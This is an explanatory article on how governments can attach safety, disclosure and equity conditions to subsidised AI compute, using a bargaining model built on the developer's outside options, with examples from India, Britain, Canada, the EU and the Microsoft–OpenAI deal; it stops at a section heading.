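# Bargaining power and outside options in conditional public compute offers

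## What does a state offer, and when is it worth accepting?

In a conditional public compute offer, a government gives an AI developer computing power, or money towards it, and the developer agrees to terms in return. The terms may concern safety testing, disclosure, security, ownership, or where the work happens. Unlike a regulation, an offer leaves the developer free to refuse and buy its computing elsewhere. The terms a state can obtain therefore depend on the developer's outside option, the best thing it can do if it refuses, which negotiation theorists call the best alternative to a negotiated agreement. A company may accept demanding terms if it has no other way to train its model, but it has no reason to accept any if it can rent the same machines at the same price.

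Governments have a particular reason to bargain with computing power rather than another input. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) point out that data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy, while chips are physical objects whose owner can exclude people and measure how much anyone uses. This control covers only the owner's own chips, so a developer that a ministry shuts out of the national supercomputer can still use commercial clouds.

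### Compute, GPU-hours and the cost of a run

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models. Training, the stage at which a model learns from large amounts of data, takes more compute than any other part of development. GPUs, chips originally designed for graphics that also suit the arithmetic of AI, do most of this work. Engineers measure compute in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations, or in GPU-hours, each of which is one chip working for one hour. For example, the Indian start-up Sarvam received a public subsidy for 4,096 of Nvidia's H100 chips over six months, as Outlook Business reported in *Sarvam AI to Open‑Source IndiaAI Mission’s Foundational LLMs*. Running day and night, those chips would supply about 18 million GPU-hours.

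Turning FLOP into money takes one formula, which Denain and Wu (2026) set out in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical top speed that real training reaches. For the main phase of training, Denain and Wu assume utilisation of 15% to 35%, on a chip with a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour. At 25% utilisation, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP needs about 1.1 million GPU-hours, which cost about $2.2 million at $2 an hour. The same run costs $1.2 million at 35% utilisation and $1.50 an hour, and $5.6 million at 15% and $3.00. The size of a developer's model is therefore not enough to work out its bill, which also depends on how well the developer uses its chips and the price it can get.

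Companies also need compute for more than the final training run, which produces the model they release. Before it comes a long series of experiments, trial runs and abandoned models. Denain and Wu, who work with the research organisation Epoch AI, estimate that final runs took 9.6% of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024. For two much smaller Chinese companies, they use disclosures from stock market listings to estimate shares of 22.6% of $141 million (MiniMax) and 12.3% of $216 million (Z.ai). These figures are uncertain. About 40% of MiniMax's final-run compute rests on a rough guess about one video model, and leaving out that model's family lowers the company's share to about 12%. Still, all three companies spent most of the money on something other than the final run.

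If a government promises to "pay 40% of training costs" and the promise covers only the final run, then at OpenAI's 2024 proportions it covers about 4% of the company's research compute. Let C be what the developer would pay for the compute in the project the offer concerns, at the lowest price it could get without the state. The project might be one run or a run with all its experiments, which can make C five or ten times larger. But a condition may reach well beyond the project. An audit of a company's security covers the whole company, even if the state paid for only part of one model.

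### Three forms of offer

Governments provide public compute by running their own machines, working through partnerships, and subsidising the use of commercial clouds, according to *Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025), a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute based partly on interviews with more than 20 policymakers and experts. A developer may be offered time on a public machine, credits that lower the price of compute, or a refund of part of its bill from a private provider.

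Time on a public machine usually costs the user nothing. EuroHPC JU's *FAQs* describe access through its calls to the European Union's shared supercomputers as free of charge, and Sovereign AI, a British government fund, offers start-ups up to 1 million GPU-hours each. By the formula above, that is nearly enough for the 10²⁴ FLOP run. But the developer may have to adapt its code to unfamiliar hardware, and it may have to wait. On the European machines, a request for up to 50,000 GPU-hours, less than a twentieth of what the example run needs, gets an answer within four working days, according to LUMI, the supercomputer centre in Finland. Larger requests wait for a cut-off date. Demand can also far exceed supply. In *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026), Sovereign AI reported over 200 applications in three months, for more than 67 million GPU-hours.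 A developer that gets half the hours it needs has to buy the rest, so the offer saves it only half the price of the compute.

With credits or a reduced price, the developer uses a commercial supplier and the state pays part of the rate. India covers up to 40% of the cost for eligible users, as its government told the upper house of parliament, the Rajya Sabha (2025). Shenzhen covers up to 50%, according to *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026), which models such a subsidy as a fraction of compute costs that the state pays. The developer in that model gives nothing in return, so any subsidy lowers its costs. An offer is harder to judge when it carries conditions or is paid in stages. NeGD (2025), India's e-governance agency, announced grants and compute credits that are released milestone by milestone, so a developer cannot count on the whole sum when it signs.

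With reimbursement, the delay comes after the company has paid for its compute. Canada's AI Compute Access Fund refunds up to two-thirds of a smaller company's eligible costs with a Canadian cloud provider and up to half with a foreign one, according to the *Program Guide* (2025) from ISED, the federal innovation department. The company can claim at most four times a year unless its agreement provides otherwise, and ISED aims to review each claim within 30 business days. A company that borrows at 12% a year and waits four months for its refund loses about 4% of the refund to interest. Eligible costs also exclude sales taxes, data transfer fees and support plans. If those make up a tenth of the bill, a two-thirds refund covers only 60% of the total. ISED may also decide that the contribution is repayable, in which case the company has received a loan and saves only what any better credit terms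 are worth.

The share covered, s, is the fraction of C that the offer actually saves the developer. Friction, f, is the cost of using the offer, also as a fraction of C, and comes from waiting, code changes and less reliable machines.

### What the state asks for in return

Some conditions concern safety and security. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) groups possible requirements into four categories: notifying the government before a very large training run, informing it about physical and cyber security, reporting large data centres and large foreign cloud jobs, and sharing the results of safety tests. The paper discusses these as legal duties, but a ministry could write all of them into a compute contract, along with an outside audit.

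Other conditions require disclosure of research methods, serious incidents, or the model's weights, which are the learned numbers that make it work. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without paying its maker. Davies and Vipra found that the most common requirements on public compute were open publication and particular licences. They also recommend exploring safety testing as a condition, but warn that overly restrictive terms could deter valuable research.

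Other terms return some of the benefit to the country, such as equity, local use or public access. Davies and Vipra found that equity and profit-sharing were little used as of early 2025. India's government later expected to end up with 1–2% of Sarvam in return for subsidised compute, the Free Press Journal reported, citing The Economic Times. Britain's Sovereign AI took a weaker claim, a right of first refusal on future investment in the first start-ups to which it gave compute, according to Public Sector Executive. Canada requires its recipients to have research teams in the country, and from April 2027 it will refund only Canadian compute.

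The acceptance test counts only the added cost of the conditions, K, which is what they cost the developer beyond what the law and its own habits already require, however demanding they sound. Sovereign AI expects recipients to comply with all applicable laws, including copyright law. This adds almost nothing to K, because a company that refuses the compute still has to obey the law. The EU's Frontier AI Grand Challenge offers a single winner up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's computing capacity for a year, as the European Commission announced in *Turning strategy into action* (2026). In return, the model must comply with the EU AI Act and have open weights and an open architecture, according to Cineca's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge”*. Anyone who puts such a model on the European market must already comply with the Act. The openness requirement is a real concession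 for a company that sells access to a closed model, but it adds almost nothing to K for one that always meant to publish.

When a company can choose which condition to meet, K is the cost of the less expensive one. LUMI reported that four start-ups that shared 8 million GPU-hours in an earlier European competition were expected either to release their models under a non-commercial open licence or to publish their findings. A company with a valuable model would choose to publish its findings, so its K is the cost of writing a paper.

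Equity belongs in K too, even though no money leaves the company at signing. Sarvam's funding round valued the company at about $1.5 billion, so a 1–2% stake would be worth $15–30 million. Outlook Business reported a subsidy of ₹98.68 crore, or about $11 million. It would be unfair to judge the original decision by this comparison, since nobody could know the later valuation when the deal was made, and the company may have had further support. But it does show that a small stake can become worth more than the compute it paid for.

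### The acceptance test

Suppose the finished model is worth V to the developer. If the developer refuses the offer and pays for its own compute, it ends up with

V − C

If it accepts, it pays only the part of the bill that the state does not cover, (1 − s)C. It also bears the friction, fC, and the added cost of the conditions, K. It ends up with

V − (1 − s)C − fC − K

Subtract the first line from the second. V drops out, since the developer gets the same model either way, and what remains is

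(s − f)C − K

This is the state's leverage: the amount by which accepting beats refusing once the developer has counted all its costs. Accepting pays when (s − f)C is at least K. Dividing by C gives the same test as a percentage. The share covered must reach

f + K/C

which is the threshold share. At exactly that share the developer has no reason to prefer either course.

The derivation assumes that the developer would train the same model without the state's help. If the developer could not raise the money to do so, its payoff from refusing would not be V − C, and the comparison between accepting and refusing would change.

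Suppose a developer can buy the compute for a run privately for $10 million. The state offers to cover 40% of that, which saves the developer $4 million. Friction costs 10% of the private price, or $1 million, and the conditions cost another $1 million, which leaves leverage of $2 million. The threshold share is 10% + $1M/$10M, or 20%, so the state is offering twice the share the developer needs to break even.

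Leverage is also the room left for further conditions. The state in the example could add a second audit or a disclosure duty costing up to $2 million before the developer would do better to walk away. How much of that room the state can use depends on its bargaining with the developer. In total, the conditions can cost the developer at most the $4 million subsidy minus the cost of friction. If friction were as large as the share covered, there would be no room for any conditions. For example, a 10% discount on machines that cost 10% extra to use would not offset even the lightest reporting duty.

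The developer applies the acceptance test after its application has succeeded. Under ISED's guide, a successful applicant has 30 business days to accept its funding agreement and cannot renegotiate it, so the agreement is a posted offer that the developer can only take or leave. By then the developer cannot recover the cost of preparing the application, so that cost does not belong in K or f. It does matter earlier, when the developer decides whether to apply and should also discount the award's value by its chance of winning. A programme's offer can therefore be well worth accepting and still attract few applicants.

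### Measuring the offer against the wrong price

An offer is worth the difference between its price and what the developer would otherwise pay. The most common mistake is to start from the list price instead. Suppose a cloud company's published rate for the run is $16 million, but the developer has a quote for $10 million, either from a cheaper supplier or negotiated with the same one. The state offers the compute for $6 million and might well announce this as a $10 million subsidy, or 62.5% off. Without the offer, the developer would have paid $10 million, so the offer is worth $4 million to it and s is 40%.

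The error causes harm when the state bases its terms on it. If friction is still $1 million and officials attach conditions costing $5 million, the developer appears to come out $4 million ahead when the compute is valued at its $10 million list price. In fact, the developer saves only $4 million and bears $6 million in costs, so it refuses, and the officials don't understand why.

India's figures show how far the answer can move with the starting price. Suppliers bidding to join the national scheme quoted an average of ₹115.85 per GPU-hour, which India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, in *Fund of Funds to Support Development of AI Infrastructure* (2025), put at 42% below market prices on average. The 40% subsidy brings that down to about ₹70. The minister responsible, Ashwini Vaishnaw, compared the ₹115.85 with a global rate of $2.50–3, or about ₹259, as Outlook Business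 reported in *AI Compute In India To Cost Less Than Half Of Global Rates*. Measured from ₹259, a start-up paying ₹70 saves 73%. From the market price that the ministry's own discount implies, roughly ₹200, it saves 65%, and from the suppliers' bids it saves 40%. (The ₹115.85 is also an average over cheaper and dearer chips. High-end ones came in at about ₹150.)

Which of these is s depends on what the particular start-up could have got by itself. If the suppliers would have sold to it at the tender price anyway, the state is giving it 40%. If only a large government tender could bring the price down that far, the start-up's own alternative is nearer ₹200, and the lower rate is part of what the state provides. The published figures are not enough to tell which case applies, but ₹259 is the least useful of the three because it is a headline rate, not a quote that anyone in India had to accept.

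The value of a state's offer should account for the developer's private discount only once. If the list price is $16 million, the developer's private quote is $10 million, and the state charges $6 million, the offer is worth $4 million. This is the difference between the private quote and the state's price. It is also the difference between the $10 million the state's offer saves off the list price and the $6 million the private quote saves. People who understand that outside options matter sometimes subtract the $6 million private discount again and value the offer at minus $2 million. Similarly, (s − f)C − K already compares accepting the offer with refusing it, so nothing more should be subtracted for the alternative.

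### When the conditions cost more than the compute

The most a state can offer with compute alone is to give it away. Then s is 100%, and even without friction the leverage is only C − K. If K is larger than C, the leverage is negative and the developer will turn down free compute.

If the conditions on the earlier $10 million run with 10% friction cost $12 million, the threshold share is 10% + 120%, or 130%. Free compute would save the developer $10 million, but friction and conditions would cost it $13 million, leaving it $3 million worse off. With 10% friction, accepting even free compute loses the developer money once K exceeds $9 million, slightly less than the cost of the run.

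This case is plausible because what a company loses by accepting some conditions doesn't depend on what the compute costs. Publishing a model's weights puts at risk the income from selling access to it. Denain and Wu estimate that MiniMax spent about $18 million on the final training of its video model Hailuo 02, with a range from $5 million to $51 million, and note that Hailuo brought in 32.7% of the company's revenue in 2025. If a government offered to pay for the whole of such a run in return for the weights, the company would get a one-off payment but put about a third of its revenue at risk, and there is no reason to expect the payment to cover what it could lose.

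A state in this position can add something other than compute to its offer. In the example, $3 million in cash would be enough, or a purchase contract worth as much to the developer. It can also drop the expensive condition and keep the cheaper ones. Sharing test results in confidence with a government institute, for instance, may cost a small fraction of what open weights would. Or it can stop making offers and legislate. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes that governments let developers assemble the compute for potentially risky frontier models only if they submit to oversight. Under such a rule, a developer that refused the state's compute would still have to meet the same requirements, so K for those requirements would fall to zero.

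## What would the developer do without the offer?

The acceptance test depends on C, the cost of the compute at the developer's cheapest alternative, which can't be looked up in a price list. A developer that refuses public compute might rent chips, use a cluster it already owns, take money from an investor that also sells it compute, accept another government's offer, or train something smaller. Its outside option is whichever of these leaves it best off. A state that overlooks that option will overestimate how much it can ask for in return for the compute.

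### Renting chips

In mid-October 2026, an hour on an H100 cost $2.74 on an index of actual deals with specialised GPU clouds, while the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). AWS, Amazon's cloud business, charged $5.97 an hour for capacity that customers reserve and pay for in advance, according to an October 2026 update of IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025). The 10²⁴ FLOP run needs 1.1 million GPU-hours at 25% utilisation, so it would cost $3.1 million at the lowest of these prices and $6.7 million at the highest.

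Since C is the cheapest alternative, the lower figure is the natural starting point, but only for a developer that could get it. A company whose data and tools are already with one large cloud provider may find it cheaper to pay the higher rate than to move. When the chips differ, hourly prices can also mislead, and the better comparison is the cost of the finished run. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reported that the B200, a newer Nvidia chip, rented for an implied $9.52 an hour in late November. That is about three and a half times the H100 rate, but the B200 is still cheaper if it finishes the run more than three and a half times as fast.

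Sometimes a developer can't get chips at the going price. In early 2026, on-demand capacity had sold out across every type of GPU, and customers who held some would not give it up, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. If a developer would have to wait three months for rented chips and lose $1 million in sales, renting at $3.1 million really costs it $4.1 million. A state that can supply the chips at once then has $1 million more to bargain with, but it loses that advantage if the public machine also has a three-month queue.

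### What Indian and British compute is worth

Users of India's national scheme pay about ₹65 per GPU-hour, according to Singh's *India's AI compute race*. The lowest supplier bid for an H100 was about ₹140, Business Standard reported in *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). At ₹90 to the dollar, roughly the rate behind the Sarvam subsidy figures, the $2.74 market price is ₹247. Comparing ₹65 with ₹247 suggests that a start-up saves 74%, but the comparison may be misleading.

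But the ₹65 is not an H100 price. Singh does not tie it to any chip, and it is close to the average supplier bid less the 40% subsidy. That average covers very different chips. An official quoted by Business Standard gave example rates of ₹168 for AMD's MI300X and ₹57 for Intel's Gaudi 2, so the Gaudi 2 costs less than ₹65 even before any subsidy.

For a like-for-like comparison, take 40% off the H100 bid, which leaves ₹84. Against the market's ₹247 the saving is 66%. Against the ₹140 bid it is 40%. On the 10²⁴ FLOP run, with friction at 10%, the room for conditions comes to:

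| If the start-up could otherwise buy at | C | Share covered | Left for conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ₹247, the market rate | $3.1 million | 66% | $1.7 million |
| ₹140, the supplier's bid | $1.7 million | 40% | $0.5 million |

The choice of alternative changes the state's leverage by a factor of more than three, far more than the choice of chip does. Some evidence now supports the higher row. Officials told Business Standard that the government would probably encourage suppliers to sell spare capacity worldwide, because Indian demand was too low. They also said commercial rates would have to be above the bids. If they are right about rates, a start-up couldn't have bought at ₹140 on its own. The officials were unnamed and defending their own scheme, so an actual price quote to an unsubsidised Indian customer would be better evidence.

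Friction may also be well above 10%. Abhijeet Kate, a cloud consultant whom Singh interviewed, said a seven-day cap on leases created "real operational risk" for companies adapting existing models. The 10²⁴ FLOP run would take more than 11 days even on 4,096 H100s. Sarvam had its chips for six months, so it must have been on other terms. Omprakash Subbarao, who runs a research and development body at the Indian Institute of Science, cited past downtime on the national AI supercomputer and a stock of chips better suited to running models than to training large ones.

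Britain's Open-Source AI Builder Fund supports developers who publish their code. According to Computer Weekly's *Government aims to make UK top spot for open source AI*, the government valued 160,000 GPU-hours at £500,000. That is £3.13 an hour, or about $4 if a pound buys $1.30. The announcement did not specify the chip. If it is an H100, the official value is above the median advertised rate, and a developer able to rent at $2.74 an hour should value the hours at about £340,000, a third less than the official value. If it is an older chip, the hours are worth even less. The whole fund would supply about a seventh of the 10²⁴ FLOP run, though that may be plenty for a prototype.

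### Using a cluster it already owns

When a company owns its chips, the value of their compute depends on what else the company could do with them during the hours in question, not on the purchase price, which is already spent. A company may misjudge that value by treating the compute as nearly free or by pricing it from its accounts.

An H100 card cost $25,000 to $35,000 in July 2026, according to Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026). A $30,000 price spread evenly over six years comes to 57 cents an hour, not counting the server, power and staff. The owner could rent the card out for about $2.74 an hour. According to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz found a similar gap for every GPU model it tracked, with rental prices 9% to 143% above what depreciating the cards evenly over six years would imply. The firm invests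 in technology companies, and its data came from Ornn Data. If the owner can find a tenant, it gives up the rent for each hour it uses the card for its own training.

Many companies can't find a tenant for their spare chips, because of security rules or because renting out machines is a separate business. Chips that would otherwise stand idle cost only their power and upkeep, say 40 cents per chip-hour. The 10²⁴ FLOP run then costs its owner about $450,000 instead of $3.1 million. Suppose a state offers the run for free, with friction of 10% and conditions that cost $1 million. Of two companies with the same hardware, the one with a tenant waiting gains about $1.8 million by accepting, since it can rent out its own chips meanwhile, while the one with idle chips loses about $600,000.

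For a company that is short of compute, an hour of public compute saves only $2.74 as long as the company can rent extra chips at that price. When the rental market has sold out, the public hour may be worth far more, because it frees an hour of the company's own compute for an experiment that would otherwise have to wait.

### Compute from an investor

Large cloud companies also invest in AI developers, which then spend much of the money on the investor's cloud. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission, gives the most detailed account of the terms. The agency ordered the companies in three partnerships (Microsoft and OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic, and Google and Anthropic) to hand over internal documents.

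Staff found that the cloud companies received significant equity or rights to a share of profits, and certain revenue-sharing rights. At least one cloud company could consult with its partner's leadership and received advance notice of important decisions. At least one developer could not launch a new model on its own service before putting it on the partner's cloud. According to public accounts, Google had invested $2.55 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic had agreed to spend at least $3 billion on Google's cloud and, over five years, at least $4 billion with Amazon.

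The investors' information rights went further than what most governments ask for. One cloud company saw its partner's weekly revenue trends, and one planned to train its own models on the output of its partner's models. All three cloud companies were building AI products that might compete with those of the developers they had funded, so the developers were sharing this information with possible rivals. A duty to report serious incidents to a ministry seems mild by comparison, though a developer may still fear leaks or new regulation more than it fears its investor.

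In return, the developers got capital, engineering help and discounted compute. Some of their discounts were much larger than certain advertised ones, and Google publicly offered about 56% off some GPU services for a three-year commitment. FTC staff couldn't say how these discounts compared with those other customers negotiated privately.

These findings cover only the three largest partnerships, based on documents submitted up to September 2024, and not every term applied to all three. The agency also blacked out much of the evidence to protect trade secrets. Two commissioners, Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, disagreed with part of the exercise (Ferguson 2025, *Concurring and Dissenting Statement*). Still, the report rules out the assumption that private compute comes without conditions.

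C should include the costs of those private conditions. Suppose an investor pays $10 million for shares that the founders think are worth $12 million. In return, the developer must spend $8 million on the investor's cloud, for compute that would cost $10 million to rent elsewhere, and must use no other cloud, which costs it another $1 million. The compute costs the developer $11 million in total, made up of $8 million in cash, $2 million in underpriced shares and $1 million from using only one cloud. If the developer can rent the compute elsewhere for $10 million, it should do so, and C is $10 million. If it can't rent and this deal is its best alternative, C is $11 million. A state that counted only the $8 million in cash would then undervalue its own offer by $3 million.

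Such deals can also make later alternatives more expensive. FTC staff noted that OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move its services to Microsoft's cloud, Azure, and that changes to its public code suggest it was still moving 17 months later. Software written for one company's chips may need rewriting for another's. A developer in that position would find it hard to move its work to any public machine that differs from the one it uses.

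### How Microsoft's terms for OpenAI changed

If private terms depend on a developer's alternatives, OpenAI's terms should have improved as it found other suppliers. Its early history fits this. GeekWire reported from court filings that in 2016 OpenAI ran its research on AWS under a deal that gave it $50 million of computing for a $10 million commitment. A state covering 40% of the list price could not have competed with that. When the contract was about to expire, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, negotiated a $50 million compute donation from Microsoft. By 2017 he was asking Microsoft for discounts worth hundreds of millions more. Microsoft's executives doubted the value of OpenAI's work, according to emails described by Sherwood News, but the company later invested, in part to keep OpenAI away from Amazon.

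Microsoft invested its first $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and became its exclusive cloud provider. They reaffirmed the exclusivity in January 2023, when Microsoft announced that Azure would power all of OpenAI's research, products and services for developers. The terms have loosened three times since.

In January 2025 Microsoft exchanged its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's new computing capacity for a right of first refusal, which let it take new business before OpenAI gave it to anyone else (Microsoft, 2025). The change coincided with the launch of Stargate, a data centre venture funded by Microsoft's rival Oracle, SoftBank and the Abu Dhabi investor MGX, among others, according to Data Center Dynamics. This is the best evidence that other suppliers affected the terms, because the terms changed when those suppliers arrived. But Microsoft had other reasons to agree. It had told investors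 in July 2024 that it was short of AI capacity, and a supplier that can't meet its customer's demand loses less by giving up exclusivity. It also received a large new commitment from OpenAI to buy Azure services.

Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal in October 2025, in an agreement that Microsoft (2025) set out when OpenAI reorganised as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Other suppliers were clearly available by then, but OpenAI still agreed in return to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products now ran to 2032. OpenAI also obtained Microsoft's support for the reorganisation, so the compute terms were part of a much larger deal.

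The latest revision, in April 2026, made Microsoft's licence non-exclusive and let OpenAI sell all its products through any cloud, although they still ship first on Azure, according to Microsoft (2026). A rival certainly prompted this revision. Two months earlier, Amazon had agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI had added $100 billion to its spending on AWS, as index.vn reported. Microsoft feared that OpenAI's plan to sell through AWS would break their contract, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, and considered legal action, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026). But this dispute was mainly about where OpenAI could sell its products, and OpenAI had already won the freedom to buy compute elsewhere.

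Microsoft also gained from the April deal. It stopped paying OpenAI a share of its sales of OpenAI's models, while OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue until 2030, up to a cap. It also got rid of a clause that could have cut off its access if OpenAI built artificial general intelligence, a system better than people at most work that earns money. "We gave up exclusivity in return for certainty," a person familiar with Microsoft's position told the Financial Times, in a report carried by The Irish Times. Six months later, Microsoft was still earning about $10 billion a quarter from its agreements with OpenAI, nearly 11% of its revenue, according to 24matins' *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (2026).

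So other suppliers probably helped OpenAI loosen the terms, but Microsoft's shortage of chips, OpenAI's reorganisation and what OpenAI gave in exchange also played a part. The looser terms also sometimes came first, as when Amazon invested four months after Microsoft had given up its right of first refusal. If a contract forbids a company to use a supplier, that supplier is not much of an outside option until the contract is changed.

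The amounts matter more than the causes for a state hoping to influence a company of this size. Sovereign AI offers a British start-up at most 1 million GPU-hours, worth about $2.7 million at the H100 rate. OpenAI's $250 billion commitment to Azure would pay for about 90,000 such grants.

### Accepting another government's offer

A second government can be the alternative that counts, if the developer is eligible. Take the earlier example, in which a state covers 40% of a $10 million run and has $2 million of leverage after friction and conditions. Now suppose another government covers 50%. Its machines are unfamiliar and the team would have to open an office abroad, so friction is 20%, and its conditions cost $1.5 million. By the same formula, accepting the foreign offer beats buying privately by

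(50% − 20%) × $10M − $1.5M = $1.5 million

The home state's offer is still better, but only by $500,000. If the home state added a $1 million audit, the developer would leave, though it would have accepted the audit had there been no second offer.

This works only for companies that can move. Canada requires a research team in the country, which adds little to K for a company in Toronto but a lot for one in Bangalore that would have to hire people to qualify. The foreign government must also have machines available when the developer needs them, and an application still under review is worth less than a confirmed offer.

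India plans to let its suppliers sell worldwide. A foreign developer could then rent the same chips at commercial rates instead of accepting the terms that come with an Indian subsidy.

### Training less

A developer may also decide not to train the model. It can train a smaller one, or fine-tune a model with open weights by training it further on the developer's own data, which needs far less compute. Kanishk Agrawal, the chief technology officer of an Indian IT company, told Singh that his firm mainly fine-tunes and runs existing models, and that training a language model from scratch was impractical for many start-ups. Kate estimated that about 60% of demand for India's subsidised chips came from start-ups that mostly run models for customers, and another quarter from fine-tuning. Only a small group was training large models over long periods, though he estimated that training used around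 80% of the hours consumed.

With this alternative, V doesn't drop out of the calculation, because the developer no longer gets the same model either way. Suppose the full model is worth $14 million to the developer and costs $10 million to train privately, which leaves $4 million. A fine-tuned open model would be worth only $7 million but would cost $1 million, which leaves $6 million. Without a public offer, the developer will fine-tune, and it is $2 million better off than if it had bought the compute for the full model. The state's offer has to make up that $2 million as well. In the example where the state had $2 million of leverage, it now has none, because the threshold share has risen from 20% to the 40% it is offering.

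As open models improve, the $7 million in this example rises, and so does the share that a state must cover. A state can still get companies to accept conditions if they need their own model, for instance because no open model handles their language well. It will have much less success with a company whose customers can't tell its model from an open one.

### Developers that cannot raise the money

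A start-up that is short of cash values a dollar today more than a dollar in three years, but all these comparisons treat the two as equal. Let λ be the number of later dollars that one dollar now is worth to the developer. A company that can borrow for a year at 12% has a λ of about 1.12. A founder has a λ of 2 if, to raise $1 million now, she must sell shares that she expects to be worth $2 million later.

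Split the cost of the conditions into K(now), which the developer bears during the project, and K(later). The subsidy and the friction both fall in the present, so accepting pays if

λ × [(s − f)C − K(now)] − K(later) ≥ 0

Divide by λC and rearrange, and the threshold share becomes

f + K(now)/C + K(later)/(λC)

Only the later cost shrinks as cash gets scarcer. With friction of 10%, a $10 million run and conditions that cost $5 million, the thresholds are:

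| λ | If the $5 million falls due now | If it falls due later |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 1.12 | 60% | 55% |
| 2 | 60% | 35% |
| 5 | 60% | 20% |

This is why such firms accept equity stakes and future obligations more readily than immediate costs. A security audit required before training is paid for with the same cash as chips and salaries. A stake like the one India expected in Sarvam takes nothing from this year's budget and costs the founders nothing if the company fails. A state could pay for a $1 million audit itself, and a start-up with a λ of 2 would accept up to $2 million of additional later obligations in return.

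Founders may regret the bargain if the company succeeds. Microsoft had reportedly invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI by October 2024, and a year later it valued its stake at about $135 billion, nearly ten times as much. Part of that gain compensated Microsoft for the risk that OpenAI would fail. It is hard to know whether OpenAI could have done better. FTC staff noted that AI developers may have few cloud companies and funders to choose from, and that it was unclear whether they could get compute and capital without accepting the other terms attached.

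The timing of the subsidy matters as much as the timing of the conditions. A start-up that can't pay its cloud bill can't claim a refund like Canada's, however high the percentage.

A developer may have too little money to train the model without the state. In the earlier example, the model is worth $14 million and costs $10 million. Leaving λ aside, if the company has only $7 million and can raise no more, it can't train the model alone. If the state covers 40%, the company spends all its money, $6 million on the remaining cost and $1 million on friction. The model is worth $7 million more than the company spent, so if its only alternative is to do nothing, it would accept conditions that later cost it up to $7 million. A richer company that could have trained the same model anyway would accept conditions costing no more than $3 million, because it could have made a $4 million profit by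 itself.

But a poor company may still have alternatives. If this one can fine-tune an open model for $1 million and come out $6 million ahead, the maximum cost of the conditions it will accept falls from $7 million to $1 million. Officials should find out what a company could build with the money it has before assuming it will accept any conditions.

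## What do safety and disclosure conditions cost a developer?

Safety and disclosure conditions reduce the value of an offer by K, the cost they add to what the developer would spend anyway. If the state requires a $1 million audit and the developer already pays $800,000 for a similar one, the requirement adds only $200,000 to K, because the developer would spend the other $800,000 even if it refused the compute. How much a developer would spend anyway depends largely on the law and on what it has already promised.

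### What the law already requires

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, have applied since August 2, 2025, though models already on the market then have two more years to comply (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). The EU's AI Office could not enforce these duties against new models until a year after they began to apply (Hill, *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). The heaviest duties fall on models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, which the Act presumes to pose systemic risk.

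California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and sets extra duties for developers whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year, according to Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California’s AI Safety Law*. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reported that an amendment gave the act the same $500 million revenue threshold.

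| Condition in a compute contract | Does the EU AI Act already require it? | Do SB 53 and the RAISE Act? |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Yes, for systemic-risk models | Yes |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Yes, for systemic-risk models | Large developers must assess catastrophic risks and publish a summary |
| Outside audit | No general duty | No |
| Security for model weights | Yes, for systemic-risk models | Large developers must publish their security practices and follow them |
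| Publication of training methods | Only a summary of the training data | No |
| Open weights | No | No |

At the prices used earlier, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $220 million, a hundred times as much as the 10²⁴ FLOP example. Most start-ups that apply for public compute are therefore too small for the American laws to affect them, so nearly the whole cost of a safety condition counts toward their K. The largest developers already bear much of that cost, but a grant of public compute is worth least to them.

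A law and a compute condition may both require incident reports but set different deadlines. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025). New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). The EU's voluntary code of practice allows two days for serious damage to critical infrastructure, five for a cybersecurity breach and ten for a death, according to *How to Comply With the EU’s AI Act*. If a compute contract demands a report within 72 hours, a company that already reports to New York within that time only has to send a second copy, but one used to California's 15 days may have to pay people to be on call at weekends.

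Subtracting the cost of legal duties from K also assumes that the company obeys the law. The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. Suppose a developer would rather risk that fine than spend $5 million on a change the law requires. If a compute contract forces it to make the change, K is $5 million minus the fines it expected to pay.

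Illinois' SB 315 needs the same check, especially for any duty to hire an outside auditor.

### How a promise lowers K

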